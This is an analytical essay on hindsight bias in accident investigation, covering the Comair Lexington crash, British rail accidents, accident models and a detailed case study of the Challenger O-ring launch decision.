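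That goes too far. When the captain suggested a more direct approach, the first officer replied that they would "have to scramble to get down", which is decent evidence that they were hurrying, regardless of what happened next. But a comparison with other flights would have helped the investigators, because crews running nearly two hours late may well talk like this on many flights that land safely.

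Investigators next compare what people did with what the rules required. Dekker complains that they often find the rule in the files only after the accident, and that practice nearly always departs from written procedure somewhere, even on safe days. This complaint has little force against Hidden's criticism of the missing wire count at Clapham, because managers had demanded the count in writing well before the crash. It doesn't quite fit Lexington either, because airline pilots know that they must not chat about unrelated matters while taxiing, and this crew spent 40 seconds discussing other airlines' hiring practices. But the NTSB also said that the chat made them lose track of their position, and breaking the rule doesn't prove that. It would help to know how often crews chat while taxiing and still reach the right runway.

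### Where the search stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to decide when to stop. The factor at which the investigator stops, and which they name as the origin of the accident, is called the root cause. Investigators often stop because they have found something to fix, found somebody to blame or run out of time, so the word "root" is misleading if it is taken to mean that there were no earlier causes.

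Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search for a cause tends to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. American investigators of military air crashes in the 1940s often stopped at the pilot. They reasoned that since other pilots flew the same aircraft safely, the one who crashed must have been at fault. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones asked why pilots misread instruments and moved the wrong controls. They found that the cockpit layout made particular mistakes common, especially when pilots were busy. Pilots performed differently once designers changed the layout.

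After the Comair crash at Lexington, board members who agreed about the facts differed on how far to trace the causes. The only controller in the tower had turned to paperwork after clearing the jet for take-off. The board decided that he was not a contributing factor, according to AviationPros' *NTSB: Comair crash was caused by pilots' mistakes*. One member, Deborah Hersman, agreed that the pilots' mistake was the primary cause but thought the final report should include nine more factors. Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007) mentions the controller's fatigue and short staffing among them.

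Where an investigation stops can also determine whether a disaster looks like an adoption failure or a knowledge gap. In February 2007 an express train derailed at Grayrigg, in north-west England, killing one passenger. The bars that hold the movable rails of a set of points the right distance apart had failed one after another. Five days earlier, a local manager who had volunteered to inspect that stretch of track forgot to check the points, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as done. An investigator who stopped there would call the derailment an adoption failure, because a routine check should have caught the damage.

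The official investigators then asked why the bars had failed. Rail Engineer's *From blame to better understanding* reports that nobody had ever designed such bars with a correct understanding of the forces on them, which is a knowledge gap. Both descriptions of Grayrigg are true, so someone counting each type of disaster could classify it as either.

### What "they should have" leaves out

*They Should Have …*, a chapter in a guide to investigating human error, warns against phrases such as "they failed to" and "if only they had", which describe something that did not happen. An investigator who writes that the pilots failed to check their runway has not explained why they thought they were on the right one.

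Dekker wants investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. His principle of "local rationality" holds that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and attention. To apply it, an investigator first describes what happened in the ordinary language of the job, without psychological terms such as "loss of situation awareness", and divides a long sequence into episodes. The investigator then reconstructs what the instruments and surroundings showed during each episode, and works out what the people were trying to do and so where they were probably looking. The investigator brings in psychological concepts last, linking each to particular evidence so that others can check it.

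Woods and Cook describe three ways that people who know the outcome make a situation seem simpler than it was. They assume that someone who showed knowledge in one setting, such as an exam, would have recalled it in every other. They also assume that people noticed all the information in front of them. After the Cali crash, for example, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the displays that would have shown the crew that they were turning left, towards the mountains. The information was available, but a busy crew doesn't look at every display. Finally, they know which of several conflicting goals turned out to matter most. An anaesthetist, for example, may want higher blood pressure to supply the heart but lower pressure to reduce its workload. If the patient dies, it seems obvious which goal should have had priority.

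These are good reasons to doubt a quick verdict that somebody must have known. But the principle of local rationality is nearly true by definition. Dekker writes that what people do has to make sense to them, "otherwise they would not do it". A drunk driver's decision to drive home also made sense to the driver. Investigators who follow the principle look for people's reasons, but somebody still has to judge whether those reasons were any good.

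"They should have" is also more meaningful when the question is whether a disaster was preventable. Judging that a precaution would have prevented a crash requires reasoning about what would have happened if somebody had taken it. Dekker accepts that such reasoning can help in finding countermeasures, and his own approach also relies on it. Anyone who blames the charts at Lexington is claiming that the pilots would probably have found runway 22 with correct charts.

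### Four models of an accident

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, says of investigations that "what you look for is what you find". Every investigator has an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, which determines what questions they ask. An investigator who thinks accidents come from broken parts will strip the engines, while one who blames poor management will read the minutes of meetings.

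The slogan is too strong if taken literally, because investigators at Lexington looked for a fault in the aircraft and found none. More plausibly, people seldom find a kind of cause they never looked for.

#### Root-cause chains

In the simplest model, an accident is the end of a chain of events, and removing any link would have prevented it. Plane & Pilot describes the Lexington accident this way and notes the near-compulsion to keep asking "what if?". The model is easy to use and often leads to an inexpensive remedy. But a chain has no natural first link, and investigators who want a single root cause tend to settle on an operator or a broken part. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls this "root cause seduction" and compares the result to whack-a-mole, because people fix one symptom after another and keep having the same accident.

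#### Reason's layered defences

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, such as a poor procedure or a tired worker, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Many of the holes are "latent", meaning they existed long before anyone at the front line made a mistake.

Engineering X's *Bexley train crash* applies the model to a goods train that derailed in south-east London. The track was in poor condition, the wagons were overloaded and the train was going too fast. The speedometers read about 10% low, and the driver had trained at a centre that did not teach the local speed limit for goods trains. Many trains had crossed the same track safely, probably including some that were overloaded and some that were speeding.

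Suppose each of the three faults affected one train in 20, independently of the others. All three would coincide on about one train in 8,000. After the derailment, tolerating any of the faults looks reckless, yet each had been harmless nearly every time it occurred. Faults like these can come to seem normal, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. If the same weak management caused all three, they would coincide more often, and there would have been a stronger case for acting earlier.

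#### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have accidents no matter how good their safety devices are. In these systems, parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee ("complexity"), and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in ("tight coupling"). He called these accidents "normal", meaning that they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

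Perrow's model is the only one of the four in which an investigator can conclude that no precaution short of giving up the technology would have been enough. But Perrow applied this verdict sparingly. *Barry Turner: The Under-Acknowledged Safety Pioneer* quotes him as saying that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that somebody could have prevented, and later that only a few disasters were inevitable. It also quotes the objection that complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and overlap with each other.

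Perrow's work on the Three Mile Island accident illustrates Hollnagel's point. He had a theory before he received the transcripts, and recalled that he "pounded them with it and broke it open".

#### Leveson's control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. A regulator controls an airline, an airline controls its crews, and a crew controls an aircraft. Each needs feedback from the level below, and each acts on its own understanding of what it controls. In her model, STAMP, an accident happens when nobody enforces a limit that safety depends on, often because somebody's understanding is wrong or out of date. For each person or organization involved, the investigator asks what they were responsible for, what they did that was unsafe, and why that seemed right given the information they had.

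### Lexington again

Nelson applied Leveson's model to flight 5191. The hazard was an aircraft using the wrong runway, which the aviation system was required to prevent, especially during building work. He examined the pilots and nine organisations or offices around them, including the airline, the airport, the tower, the company that made the charts and several parts of the FAA.

The pilots had passed all their checks, and colleagues described them as careful. They relied on others to tell them about changes at the airport. Building work had left the signs inconsistent with their charts and put some of the lights out of use. Several of these changes were missing from the notices, flight papers and recorded airport information that the crew received. One class of notice, for local matters, was not sent with the charts or the airline's papers, so pilots depended on the tower for it. Nelson's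 diagram of who informs whom also shows where feedback about the state of the airport should have been passed on but wasn't.

The NTSB and Nelson agree about most of the facts but answer different questions. The board asked, in effect, why this crew took off from the wrong runway when cues to the right one were available, while Nelson asked why the system allowed a competent crew to do it. It would be useful to know how other crews managed at Lexington with the same charts, signs and darkness. If nearly all of them taxied to the right runway without hesitation, the pilots' inattention explains more of the accident, but if several had started to turn onto runway 26, the airport does.

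Nelson did safety work for the pilots' union, took part in the investigation and had Dekker as his thesis supervisor, so he was not a neutral observer. He makes a good case that the pilots had poor information, but this doesn't show that better information would have stopped them.

The table compares what the four models imply. The verdict under Perrow's model is an inference from his two criteria. Taxiing is slow, and the pilots could have stopped at any point until the last few seconds.

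| Model | What the investigator looks for | Verdict on flight 5191 |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause chain | The link whose removal would have prevented the crash | The pilots did not check which runway they were on |
| Reason's layers | Defences that failed together | The pilots' mistake got past a tired controller, an understaffed tower and other weak defences, much as Hersman argued |
| Perrow's normal accidents | Complexity combined with tight coupling | Not a normal accident, so probably preventable |
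| Leveson's control structure | Who should have controlled the hazard, and what they didn't know | Several organisations let the pilots' picture of the airport go out of date |

The choice between Reason's model and Leveson's may matter less than their advocates suggest. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) analysed the Grayrigg derailment using Leveson's model, an Australian version of Reason's, and a third method that charts decisions at each level from front-line staff to government. Critics had dismissed Reason's model as a chain of events, but Underwood and Waterson found that they examined the whole system with all three methods, from the loose bolts to the management of Network Rail, the company that runs the tracks. Leveson's model gave the clearest account of missing feedback but took about twice as long to apply.

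However, they took all their evidence from the same official report, so the results were bound to overlap, whereas an investigator who used one of these methods from the first day might have interviewed different people. They also left out the last step of Leveson's method, making recommendations, so they couldn't test whether the choice of model changes what gets fixed.

### Turner's incubation period

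Investigators who focus on systems are as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else. They know that the organisation failed, and they will find outdated documents and ignored complaints in its files, much as other investigators find errors in a cockpit recording.

The British sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three disasters for *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), and later extended the work to inquiry reports covering eleven years. He concluded that a disaster has an "incubation period", often of several years, in which events that conflict with people's beliefs about the hazards build up unnoticed until something happens that exposes them all at once.

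Turner found similar features in different inquiries. People held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous, dismissed complaints from outsiders and were reluctant to fear the worst. They also concentrated on a "decoy", a real problem that distracted them from a bigger one. Clapham fits the decoy pattern quite well, because managers there were preoccupied with drivers who passed red signals.

One of the three disasters was at Aberfan, in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966, killing 144 people. According to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*, the chairman of the National Coal Board blamed an unknown spring under the heap. Villagers replied that they had known about the spring all their lives. Their knowledge of the spring therefore did not come from hindsight, but it does not follow that they knew the heap would slide.

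Turner's evidence consists of documents written after the disasters to explain them. An incubation period ends in a disaster by definition, and an inquiry includes the events that seem to have led up to it. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, but he couldn't recover what the inquiries had left out. Perrow criticized accident investigations more generally for examining systems that failed and leaving out similar ones that didn't.

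Suppose inquiries find dismissed complaints before 18 out of 20 disasters. If equally thorough inquiries would also find them in 16 out of 20 similar organisations that had no disaster, a dismissed complaint is almost useless for identifying which organisation is in danger. If they would find them in only two, it is an excellent warning sign. *Insight from hindsight* (Stockholm, 2011) lacks this comparison. Stockholm draws on 30 years of investigations, including work at Shell, and reports that nearly every in-depth case he knew of showed one or more of a few patterns, such as trusting "the system" to protect us. Without cases that turned out well, we can't tell how many of these patterns are just features of large organisations.

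One remedy is to collect the evidence before anyone knows the outcome. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) argues that an organisation with no system for learning from small incidents can recognise a disaster's precursors only in hindsight. If an organisation records incidents as they happen, investigators can later count how often the supposed warning signs were not followed by a disaster.

### Who is responsible, and what to recommend

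If everyone's actions made sense to them, it can seem that nobody was responsible. The pilots trusted the charts, the chart-makers trusted the data they received, and the officials who supplied the data were under pressure themselves. If this reasoning excuses the pilots, it should also excuse the managers.

In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, Hugh and Dekker say that people construct a finding of negligence after the event, and that hindsight bias and knowledge of the outcome invariably affect it. "Invariably" is too strong, given the mixed results from experiments on judges and jurors, and a biased finding can still be correct.

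Explaining an accident by its wider causes often moves responsibility to somebody else. After Grayrigg, the rail regulator prosecuted Network Rail for failing to provide suitable standards, training and equipment for inspecting and maintaining the points. RAIL's *Grayrigg ten years on* gives the fine as £4,118,037. Prosecuting the company seems fairer than blaming only the manager who forgot an inspection. But Underwood and Waterson cite a warning that applying Reason's model mechanically can lead investigators to attribute an accident entirely to senior management and overlook what the front-line staff did.

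Another reply to the critics is that investigators have to recommend something, so they must stop tracing causes at a point where somebody can act. That is a good reason to stop at the cockpit layout instead of at human fallibility or the history of aviation. It is a weaker reason to stop at the pilot, since telling pilots to concentrate is easy but probably not very useful.

The NTSB blamed the pilots, but its recommendations went well beyond their errors. It addressed all five of its new recommendations that day to the FAA. It wanted crews to confirm their position before entering a runway, moving maps or wrong-runway alarms in cockpits, and clearer markings at airports. It also wanted controllers to withhold take-off clearance until an aircraft had crossed every runway on its way, and to leave paperwork alone while aircraft were moving. Most of these measures would help a crew that had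 lost its way for any reason, whether bad charts or idle talk.

At Lexington, the board's choice of probable cause did not limit what it tried to fix. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) examines why recommendations don't always follow from the causes found. That can be a fault, if an organisation avoids an expensive remedy, but here it was an advantage. Readers could learn more from the recommendations than from the probable cause alone.

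### Does looking at the whole system prevent more accidents?

There is little evidence that deeper explanations lead to better remedies. Fitts and Jones provide perhaps the best example, but one success can't show how often the approach works. Stockholm found that problems can recur, and even get worse, despite well-meant efforts to fix them.

Britain's railways offer the most impressive numbers. The RAIB, which investigates railway accidents without assigning blame, began work in October 2005. *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) lists four main-line train accidents with multiple deaths between October 2000 and November 2004, and none in the years since the RAIB began. Even if the earlier rate was unusually bad and the true one was an accident every three years, the chance of going twelve years without one would be only about 2%. Something had probably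 improved. (The run ended in 2020, when a derailment at Carmont, in Scotland, killed three people.)

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from the investigations. By the end of 2003 the railways had fitted many signals with equipment to stop trains that passed them at red. Trains had also become stronger. Only one person died at Grayrigg, although the whole train derailed and most of it went down an embankment. According to an industry report quoted in Rail Engineer, the train's design and laminated windows saved lives. British investigators had also looked at whole systems before 2005, since Hidden examined British Rail's management in detail in 1989.

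A fair test would randomly assign similar incidents to teams using different investigation methods, then count how often each type of incident happened again. No such trial seems to exist. Plane crashes are so rare that a trial would take far too long, but a large group of hospitals would have enough dosing errors to run one.

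## The Challenger launch decision as a test case

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Accident investigators usually have to guess how dangerous a situation looked before the accident. For Challenger, engineers had been writing memos for years about the part that failed, and on the night before the launch they argued for hours that the weather was too cold for that part. People who have read the same documents still disagree about whether the managers should have known better.

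### What people knew before January 1986

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were steel tubes made of stacked segments. At the "field joints" between segments, putty and two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas in. The primary ring had to seal the joint within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the secondary ring was the backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the failure of these seals in a joint low on the right-hand booster caused the accident.

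Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected gas pressure to squeeze the joint shut, but a test in 1977 showed that the pressure bent it open. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Nobody expected hot gas to touch the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that it had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened, and moved the joint to "Criticality 1", the category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its requirement for a backup.

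In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and soot got past primary rings in both boosters. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint, lower on the booster, from an April flight. Its primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum Thiokol had calculated. The secondary ring held, which makes the flight a near miss. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded with a "launch constraint", a formal requirement to deal with the problem before flying again. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

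On 31 July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. If it didn't, the result would be "loss of human life". He wanted a team assigned to the problem at once. Thiokol set one up, but in October a manager began a progress report with "HELP!" and complained that other departments were obstructing the team. In August, Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters about every case of damage so far and concluded that it was "safe to continue flying".

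Hindsight can't have changed the wording of the O-ring memos, but it did lead investigators to look for those rather than for memos about other problems.

### The night of 27 January

The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers thought cold rubber would be too stiff to stay against the metal as the joint opened, and Boisjoly compared using it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

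George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change the case for flying. He later testified that he had objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

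Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Thiokol's senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol now recommended launching. It told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, that a primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

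Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly remembered the meeting in much the same way. Both were speaking after the accident, but GlobalSpec quotes a line that Boisjoly wrote in his notebook before the launch: "I sincerely hope that this launch does not result in a catastrophe." He was clearly worried, though we can't tell from this line how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

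### The flights without damage

During the teleconference, someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. Boisjoly answered that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but he had no numbers to prove it. As the Rogers Commission noted, the group compared only flights on which field-joint rings had been damaged. The seven flights were at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and it is hard to see any pattern in that list.

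Adding the flights without damage reveals the pattern, because all of them took place at 66°F or above. The first row of the table gives the comparison. (The Commission counted 20 warmer flights, but the boosters from one of them sank, so nobody knows the condition of its rings.) The last column gives the chance that all four of the coldest flights would have had damage if the same number of damaged flights had been spread at random.

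| Damage counted | 63°F or below | 66°F or above | Chance if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints | 4 of 4 flights | 3 of 19 | 1 in 250 |
| Field joints, only flights after Marshall raised the leak-test pressure | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 90 |
| Field or nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 1 in 9 |

The second row deals with another possible cause of the damage, the pressure used to test the seals. Before each flight, workers tested them with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. Marshall raised the test pressure in early 1984, and damage became more common. All four cold flights came after the change, but temperature still seems to matter when they are compared only with other flights after it.

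The third row shows that including nozzle joints makes the pattern much weaker, because nozzle rings often suffered damage in warm weather. Separating field joints from nozzle joints isn't just hindsight, because the August 1985 briefing had already called the field joint's lack of a good backup "most critical".

Some evidence supported Mulloy. Thiokol had fired eight motors on the ground at 61°F or below, including one at 40°F, and none showed field-joint damage. However, *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, notes that engineers had crawled inside the test motors and packed extra putty into the gaps, which nobody did before a flight.

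#### How large was the risk?

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) used the data available before the accident to estimate the danger. They estimated that at 31°F, the temperature of the O-rings when Challenger took off, the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13%. They thought that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to around 2%. A University of Waterloo handout uses the introduction to their paper to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

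The 13% figure is very uncertain. No shuttle had flown with its rings below 53°F, so the statisticians had to extend their curve by 22 degrees to reach 31°F. Their range of plausible values for the risk at that temperature had a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%, which suggests the risk could have been a good deal higher than 13%. They also knew which part had failed when they chose what to analyse, although Thiokol's engineers had pointed to the same part and the same cause the night before the launch.

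If the risk was 13%, Challenger had about a seven in eight chance of surviving. If it had survived, the managers could have cited a safe flight at 31°F the next time an engineer objected to launching in the cold.

#### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who writes about the design of charts, blamed the engineers' presentation. In a passage quoted in Vice's *How Challenger Exploded, and Other Mistakes Were Made*, he found a "scandalous discrepancy" between what the 13 charts needed to show and what the engineers drew. He made his own chart, which plotted damage against temperature and marked how cold Challenger's rings would be. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini went further, claiming in AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* that Tufte's slide would have saved the astronauts by showing managers that "you will kill everyone aboard".

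The ethicist Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tufte had handled the data loosely and blamed the wrong people. They pointed out that the engineers had been warning of a catastrophe for months, and had asked for data on the cause of the soot in January 1985 but not received it. The engineers argued that night that the forecast was far outside anything they had experienced, which was true and didn't depend on a trend. (The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* has a lecture on the same dispute.)

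Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply is mostly persuasive. Tufte is right that a chart of all the flights would have answered the objection about the flight at 75°F, and one of Thiokol's managers remembered that the lack of a clear correlation came up in the private discussion. Such a chart might have changed Lund's mind. But Tognazzini's claim is too strong, since an honest chart would have suggested that the crew would probably survive.

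### Three accounts of the decision

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the senior officials responsible for the launch, never heard about the teleconference. The Commission thought the two men would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

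Testimony about what people would have done deserves some suspicion because the witnesses already knew how the flight had ended. Marshall's director, William Lucas, said he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. Yet he admitted that he was told on the morning of the launch that members of Thiokol had at first recommended waiting for 53°F, and he did not pass this on. Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor is better evidence because he stated it before the accident and several people heard him.

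*The Challenger Accident* defends the Marshall managers, arguing that they had studied the joint, sincerely thought it was safe and therefore could not have predicted the disaster. It says investigators "tended to read history backwards" and ignored the successful tests. That complaint is fair for the 1970s, when test motors fired repeatedly without leaking, but less convincing for 1985, when a primary ring failed to seal and lost more rubber than the managers' own calculations allowed. The managers could not have known that Challenger would be lost, but they had good reason to doubt their safety margin.

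The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a third account in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that people had mostly followed the rules while the standard for acceptable damage shifted, a process she named normalization of deviance. At first, any damage to an O-ring surprised the engineers. They studied it, calculated how much material a ring could lose and still seal, and approved the next flight. When that flight came back safely, they treated damage within the limit as normal and judged the next case against the new standard.

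The view that everyone had come to see O-ring erosion as normal fits the August 1985 briefing better than the Commission's account does. Headquarters heard the whole history of the damage and let flights continue, so poor communication can't be the only explanation. If everyone did see erosion as normal, extra reports would have carried the same reassuring conclusion. But the Commission also found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, as NASA required.

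The managers also took too much comfort from their run of safe flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette". If every flight had carried a 3% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 48%. With a 10% risk, it would have been 8%.

### How many warnings looked as serious?

Challenger was Yudkowsky's main example of the cost of a general policy of responding to warning signs. In *Hindsight Bias*, he wrote that preventing the disaster would have meant attending to "every warning sign which seemed as severe as the O-ring problem". A commenter asked whether this was fair to Feynman, who had tried to describe a general policy for such problems and had not just complained that NASA should have fixed the O-rings.

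The 2021 LessWrong post *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* calls Yudkowsky's claim wrong. It says that no other warning was as severe, and that NASA had never launched after a major contractor explicitly advised against it. It concludes that preventing the disaster only required managers to do their jobs. The post omits Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol. It also says that Thiokol kept the engineers out of the private discussion, but about ten took part, and the managers excluded them only from the final decision. Still, NASA launched within hours of hearing a contractor's engineers advise against it.

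To settle the dispute, we would need to know how many comparable problems the shuttle programme had. Two months after the accident, NASA released its list of critical items. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA to Study 2,000 Safety-Critical Parts* (1986) reported that Challenger had 748 Criticality 1 parts, 617 of which were flying on waivers, as the O-rings were. The boosters had 59 of these waivers. Another 1,621 items could destroy the shuttle if their backups also failed.

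This strongly supports Yudkowsky if the warning was that a Criticality 1 part was flying on a waiver, because there were 616 others like it, and NASA could not have redesigned them all without giving up the shuttle. But the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) explains that NASA categorized parts by the worst that could happen if they failed, not according to how likely they were to fail. A pressure vessel that had never given any trouble could be in the same category as an O-ring that kept coming back burnt.

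It would be more useful to know how many of the 617 parts had repeatedly suffered damage that their designers had not expected, or were under a launch constraint, but neither the newspaper nor the Commission gives that number. Marshall's manager for the rocket motor called a launch constraint "a significant event in our system", which suggests that there were not hundreds of them. However, the headquarters official who signed the O-ring waiver in 1983 recalled that people at the time considered the boosters one of their smallest worries.

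At least one other worry was serious. A contributor to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recalls that in 1988 NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts were concerned about the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home after a piece of foam damaged its heat protection during launch. Chaikin points out in *The Next Accident* that NASA had accepted the shedding of foam much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. The LessWrong post is therefore probably wrong that no other warning was as severe, at least for the years before the launch. But because this second warning also came true, it is a weak reason to ignore warnings.

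In the hours before the launch, the only other contractor known to have raised a similar alarm was Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter. That morning, its managers told NASA that ice on the launch pad might break loose and hit the orbiter, and that they could not assure NASA it was safe to fly. The Commission thought Rockwell's warning was too ambiguous to count as advice not to launch, and found that ice had played no part in the accident. So a second warning looked fairly serious but concerned a danger that did not cause the accident, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. However, NASA could have acted on both warnings by waiting for warmer weather.

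### Judging the months before

The claim that decision-makers knew of the hazard holds up well for 1985. Thiokol, Marshall and NASA headquarters all knew that hot gas was damaging the O-rings and that a leak would be catastrophic, but they disagreed about how close the joint was to leaking.

It is much less clear that they had a remedy. In August 1985 Thiokol listed 43 possible designs for the field joint, some of which would have taken years to introduce. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall still disagreed about how far the joint opened, and the Commission found that neither organisation fully understood how it sealed. To that extent, the problem was a lack of knowledge. Giving Boisjoly's team more staff would have been cheap and sensible, but it probably would not have produced a new joint by January 1986.

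NASA could have stopped flying the shuttle until it had fixed the O-ring joints. This would have prevented the accident, but Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against this option. If NASA had grounded the shuttle for every problem that looked as bad, it might have flown very little. Without knowing how many such problems there were, we can't tell whether that policy would have been worthwhile.

A minimum launch temperature would have been far less disruptive. Thiokol had connected cold with leaking soot in February 1985, and a limit of 53°F would not have stopped any of the 24 earlier flights, which makes Mulloy's fear of waiting until April look exaggerated. But the laboratory evidence did not point clearly to a particular limit. When Thiokol squeezed O-rings and released them, a ring at 50°F had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. At 75°F it took 2.4 seconds, which was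 also too slow for a joint that had to seal in well under one second, yet shuttles had flown safely at that temperature. An engineer could just as easily have taken these results as a warning about all launches as about cold ones.

### Judging the final night

The case against the managers is much stronger for 27 January. They had heard the hazard described for two hours. They could have waited, as NASA had already done that day because of crosswinds, and Thiokol had first suggested a delay only until noon or the afternoon. Waiting would not have made the joint safe, but by Dalal's estimate, launching at 60°F would have removed most of the risk. The warning was not hard to pick out either, because a vice president of engineering had put it in writing and named a temperature.

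Waiting was also worth the cost, even for someone who doubted the engineers. Suppose that a delay cost $5 million and that losing the shuttle and its crew would cost $2 billion. Waiting was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Dalal's figures imply a reduction of about 11 points, so waiting would still have been worthwhile if they were forty times too high. Boisjoly couldn't prove that the joint would fail, but a delay shouldn't have required that proof.

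This judgment applies to the managers at Marshall and Thiokol who took part in the teleconference. Aldrich and Moore approved the launch without knowing that anyone at Thiokol had opposed it.

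## When a known precaution really was ignored

We can fault the managers who overrode their engineers the night before Challenger's last flight without knowing how the flight ended. Reckless decisions and some sound ones both look reckless in hindsight, so people can use "that's just hindsight" to excuse almost anything. Critics can reasonably reply that a disaster is itself some evidence that somebody took a bad risk, and that people with good evidence foresaw some disasters.

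### An outcome is evidence

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that after an event has happened, it is often rational to think the earlier evidence pointed to it more strongly than one would otherwise have thought. One reason is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence that insiders had. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a jury that learns of a derailment has reason to think it more likely that railway staff had seen signs of trouble that the jury never saw.

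Even someone with all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. In one of Hedden's examples, a person who has half-forgotten a statistical formula is estimating the chance that a chemical will give a patient cancer. One version of the formula gives 99.9% and the other 0.1%, so they settle on 50%. If the patient then gets cancer, they should conclude that the first version was almost certainly right and that the data had pointed to cancer all along.

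Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, makes a similar case about trials. He accepts that it is irrational to use an outcome when working out what you would have thought without it. (The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends even this, for people whose earlier opinion was unclear.) But he argues that an outcome can be evidence of what somebody else knew. If a product explodes, it was probably more dangerous than we had assumed, and its manufacturer was in a good position to know. Sanchirico limits this inference to cases where the other person may have been well placed to judge the risk and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew.

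Defendants often meet both conditions. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) describes a police officer who shot a driver and said the driver had reached into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed, but an appeals court held that this was irrelevant because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide whether the driver had moved as the officer described. Wittlin thinks courts should consider such evidence more often than they do.

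She also points out that drivers who hit another car while changing lanes are much more likely to have been careless than drivers who merely change lanes. The same should be true of companies. If one company in ten neglects a precaution, and doing so makes a disaster ten times as likely, just over half of all disasters will happen at the negligent companies. Anyone who hears of a disaster should therefore take a charge of neglect seriously, even before seeing any other evidence.

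### What a flood can and can't tell us

Suppose a council keeps a campsite open beside a river. A judge who has never seen the river thinks it is equally likely that it floods one summer in 100 or one summer in 10, and so puts the chance of a flood in a given summer at 5.5%. Then the campsite floods. Because a flood is ten times as likely on the more dangerous kind of river, the judge should now be 91% sure that this is one, and should raise the estimate of that summer's flood risk from 5.5% to 9.2%.

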